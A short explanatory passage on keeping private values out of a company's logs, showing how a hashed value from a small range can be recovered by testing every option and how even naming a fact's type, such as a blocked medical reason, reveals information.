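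Replacing a private value in the log with a hash, a scrambled code computed from it, can still expose the value. If Ana's limit is a whole number between 300 and 400 euros, anyone with the log can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Leaving the value out is safer. Even naming the type of fact can be revealing, since "medical reason blocked" shows that a medical reason exists. The company should therefore restrict who can read the log and delete entries once the period for complaints has passed.
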